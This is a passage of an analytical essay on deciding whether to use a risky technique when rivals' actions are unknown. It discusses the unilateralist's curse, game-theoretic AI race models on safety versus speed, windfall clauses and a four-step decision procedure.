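Outsiders can miss a harmful trial even when the harm is obvious. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city, the Soviet government for years blamed contaminated meat.

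The lack of a disaster also makes it slightly less likely that anybody tried the technique. In this example, the chance of a trial falls from 0.30 to 0.28. People overlook this when they argue that rivals must have tried the technique by now, and that it must be safe because nothing has gone wrong. The more dangerous they thought it was, the more the lack of a disaster should make them doubt that anyone has used it.

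One safe trial is much better evidence when the danger depends on a fixed fact rather than luck. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that his colleagues showed this was improbable but kept worrying until the test was over. The physics is the same every time, so one test practically ruled out the danger for bombs of that size. If a technique either always causes a visible disaster or never does, one known safe trial lowers the probability of danger from 0.50 to 0. Even a 0.3 chance that a trial took place lowers it to 0.41 if no disaster has been seen. Finding out whether a rival has tried the technique is therefore worth more effort for this kind of danger.

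Hardly any rival's record is long enough to rule out a small risk of an accident. A group would need to see about 300 safe trials in a row to rule out a 1% risk per trial with 95% confidence.

### The unilateralist's curse

The group may conclude that nobody else has gone ahead. When several groups could each start a project alone, the one that does so may be the one that most underrates the danger. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, which is similar to the winner's curse in auctions. It arises even if every group wants what is best for everyone and none is biased on average.

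In their model, a project has a true value V for the common good. Each group's estimate is V plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If V is −1, a single group wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N groups does so is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is 29% for two groups, 50% for four and 82% for ten.

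In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland.

A mistaken belief about a rival can persuade a cautious person to act. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein had similar regrets, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done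 nothing for the bomb".

A group can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. If the true values of projects are also normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. This works only if the group knows roughly how many others could act and they all follow the same rule.

### Did the others really decline?

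This correction assumes that the other groups considered the project and decided against it. But a silent rival may never have thought of it, or may have gone ahead in secret. To see how much this matters in the same model, suppose a group's own estimate is 1. Since most projects in this model have values near 0, the group's best guess before considering the others is 0.5. The table shows what the group should believe in different situations if each other group would act whenever its own estimate was positive.

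| What the other groups did | Best guess at the project's value |
|---|---|
| One considered it and secretly went ahead | 0.73 |
| None considered it | 0.50 |
| Each of four had a 0.2 chance of considering it, and none went ahead | 0.36 |
| One considered it and declined | 0.06 |
| Four considered it and declined | −0.54 |

So the same silence can be a mild warning or a decisive one, depending on how many of the silent groups ever chose whether to try. The earlier three-part prior can help estimate this. On the university laboratory's figures, the chance that the company had both the idea and the ability to test it is 0.56. The chance that it tried is 0.17, which leaves a 0.39 chance that it was able to try but chose not to. The argument that the company "could easily have done this by now" is therefore a reason to think it tried, but on these numbers it is a stronger reason to think it chose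 not to.

The company may have declined because it had better uses for its staff, which would be little evidence of danger. An outsider could also make the opposite mistake and class a group as unable to try when it had in effect decided against the project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups lack the ability to act only because they judged the project harmful early on and never developed it.

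### The case for deferring, and the case against

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the curse. Groups could share their information and reasoning, or each could adjust its own estimate as described above. They could also agree to follow a law or a majority vote even when they privately disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

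A group that can't ask its rivals without giving away the idea could imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and go ahead only if it thinks most would approve. Sometimes it can do better by asking them through a confidential intermediary, such as an outside evaluator.

The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm if everybody had always followed it, but they suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also argue that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer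 to the right balance.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, replies that those other reasons still exist. People want to fit in, institutions punish dissenters, and improvements are hard to find. Its writer prefers arguments about specific harms to a general rule in favour of deference. A commenter adds that ten people who took their opinion from the same guru shouldn't count as ten independent votes. This also applies to AI developers, whose judgements are rarely independent.

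Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three.

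That seems the right way to decide when to defer. A group can safely be the only optimist if somebody will check its work before it can do damage. A company that trains a model in private has no such check unless it arranges one. The model of the curse also assumes that every group is acting for the common good. A firm that keeps the profits but shares the harm with everyone has a further reason to go ahead when it shouldn't, so the model understates the problem for commercial rivals.

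### Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

Better information about a rival can help the group make its decision, but it can also change how much risk the group is willing to take. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Models of technology races differ on whether more information makes the race safer.

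In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, which would be equally bad for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

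The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas. When μ is low, cutting safety matters more than skill.

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

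If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally raises the risk, although the last row shows that full information can be safer than partial information. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either, but a real laboratory can hardly choose not to know its own capability.

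Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead only improves a state's chances. The size of the improvement depends on a number they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 10. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they are close. In the model, the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public is usually safer than letting each state know only its own.

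They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one, because it is then clear how effort turns into results. A new training method for a familiar kind of model may fit that description. If so, Armstrong and colleagues' more pessimistic result may be closer to the truth for many AI techniques.

In both of these models, a team learns how strong its rivals are but can't watch what they do and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. They continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves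 by staying level with safety.

In one version, a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before release, as Claude Mythos Preview did for six weeks. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole of that time before its rival notices, and then keeps its lead even if the rival starts racing too. A long lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. As an example, suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the firm's own capability raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's lowers them at rate 1, and the discount rate is 3. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits, in arbitrary units of time:

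| Rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | They can't, whatever the lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Shorter lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it. Racing by both firms is also stable at every lag, because neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the firms could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

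Their other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that more transparency can backfire. In it, a firm that stops can't start again, and neither firm is sure its rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. The problem disappears when detection is faster still.

These models conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of information. You have a reason to cut corners if you learn that a rival is almost as strong as you are, but knowing what the rival is doing lets you keep an agreement and respond if the rival breaks it. Whether a rival has tried a risky technique is mostly information about what it is doing, but a laboratory can also learn from the answer that it has fallen behind.

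That could be dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the chance to recover from a disadvantage made the unsafe option attractive. Players' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices once the experimenters controlled for their position and the game so far. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that is far behind tends to compete less. Hostility may explain the difference. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

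News of a rival's success can also remove a reason for caution by showing that the technology is possible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race to build superintelligence or pause. They find that pausing is in a state's own interest under a wider range of conditions when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

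Competitors can also make commitments before they know who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, so firms cut safety less. If the pledge is half the profits and firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. The leader that was 0.3 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.30. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, but Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities.

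### Deciding without an answer

A group that can't find out what its rival has done can still make a reasonable decision in four steps.

1. Write down the exact claim, with a date and the stage it concerns. "By 1 October the company had trained a model of at least a billion parameters this way, successfully or not" is a claim that somebody could later check.
2. Give a range instead of a single number. For the company in the earlier example, uncertainty about its willingness alone gave a range of 0.06 to 0.34.
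3. Name the evidence that would change the estimate, and by how much, before looking for it. A clean report from a good evaluator should lower it a great deal, and another month of silence hardly at all.
4. Check whether the decision is the same at both ends of the range.

Suppose the harm can happen only once, and an attempt by the company would already have caused it. The laboratory thinks going ahead would do 10 units of good and being first would do 40 units of harm. It should go ahead only if 40(1 − a) is less than 10, which requires a to be above 0.75. The whole range from 0.06 to 0.34 is below that, so the laboratory should hold back, and investigating the company further is unlikely to change this. If being first would do only 12.5 units of harm, the break-even point is 0.2, which is inside the range, so it would be worth trying to find out more.

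If every trial has its own risk, it matters much less whether the company has already tried the technique. With the 20% and 1% hypotheses from earlier, the laboratory faces a 10.5% chance of harm from its own trial. Proof that the company had already run one safe trial would lower this to 9.5%. Few groups would refuse the first risk and accept the second, so the laboratory would do better to spend its time studying the technique's dangers directly.
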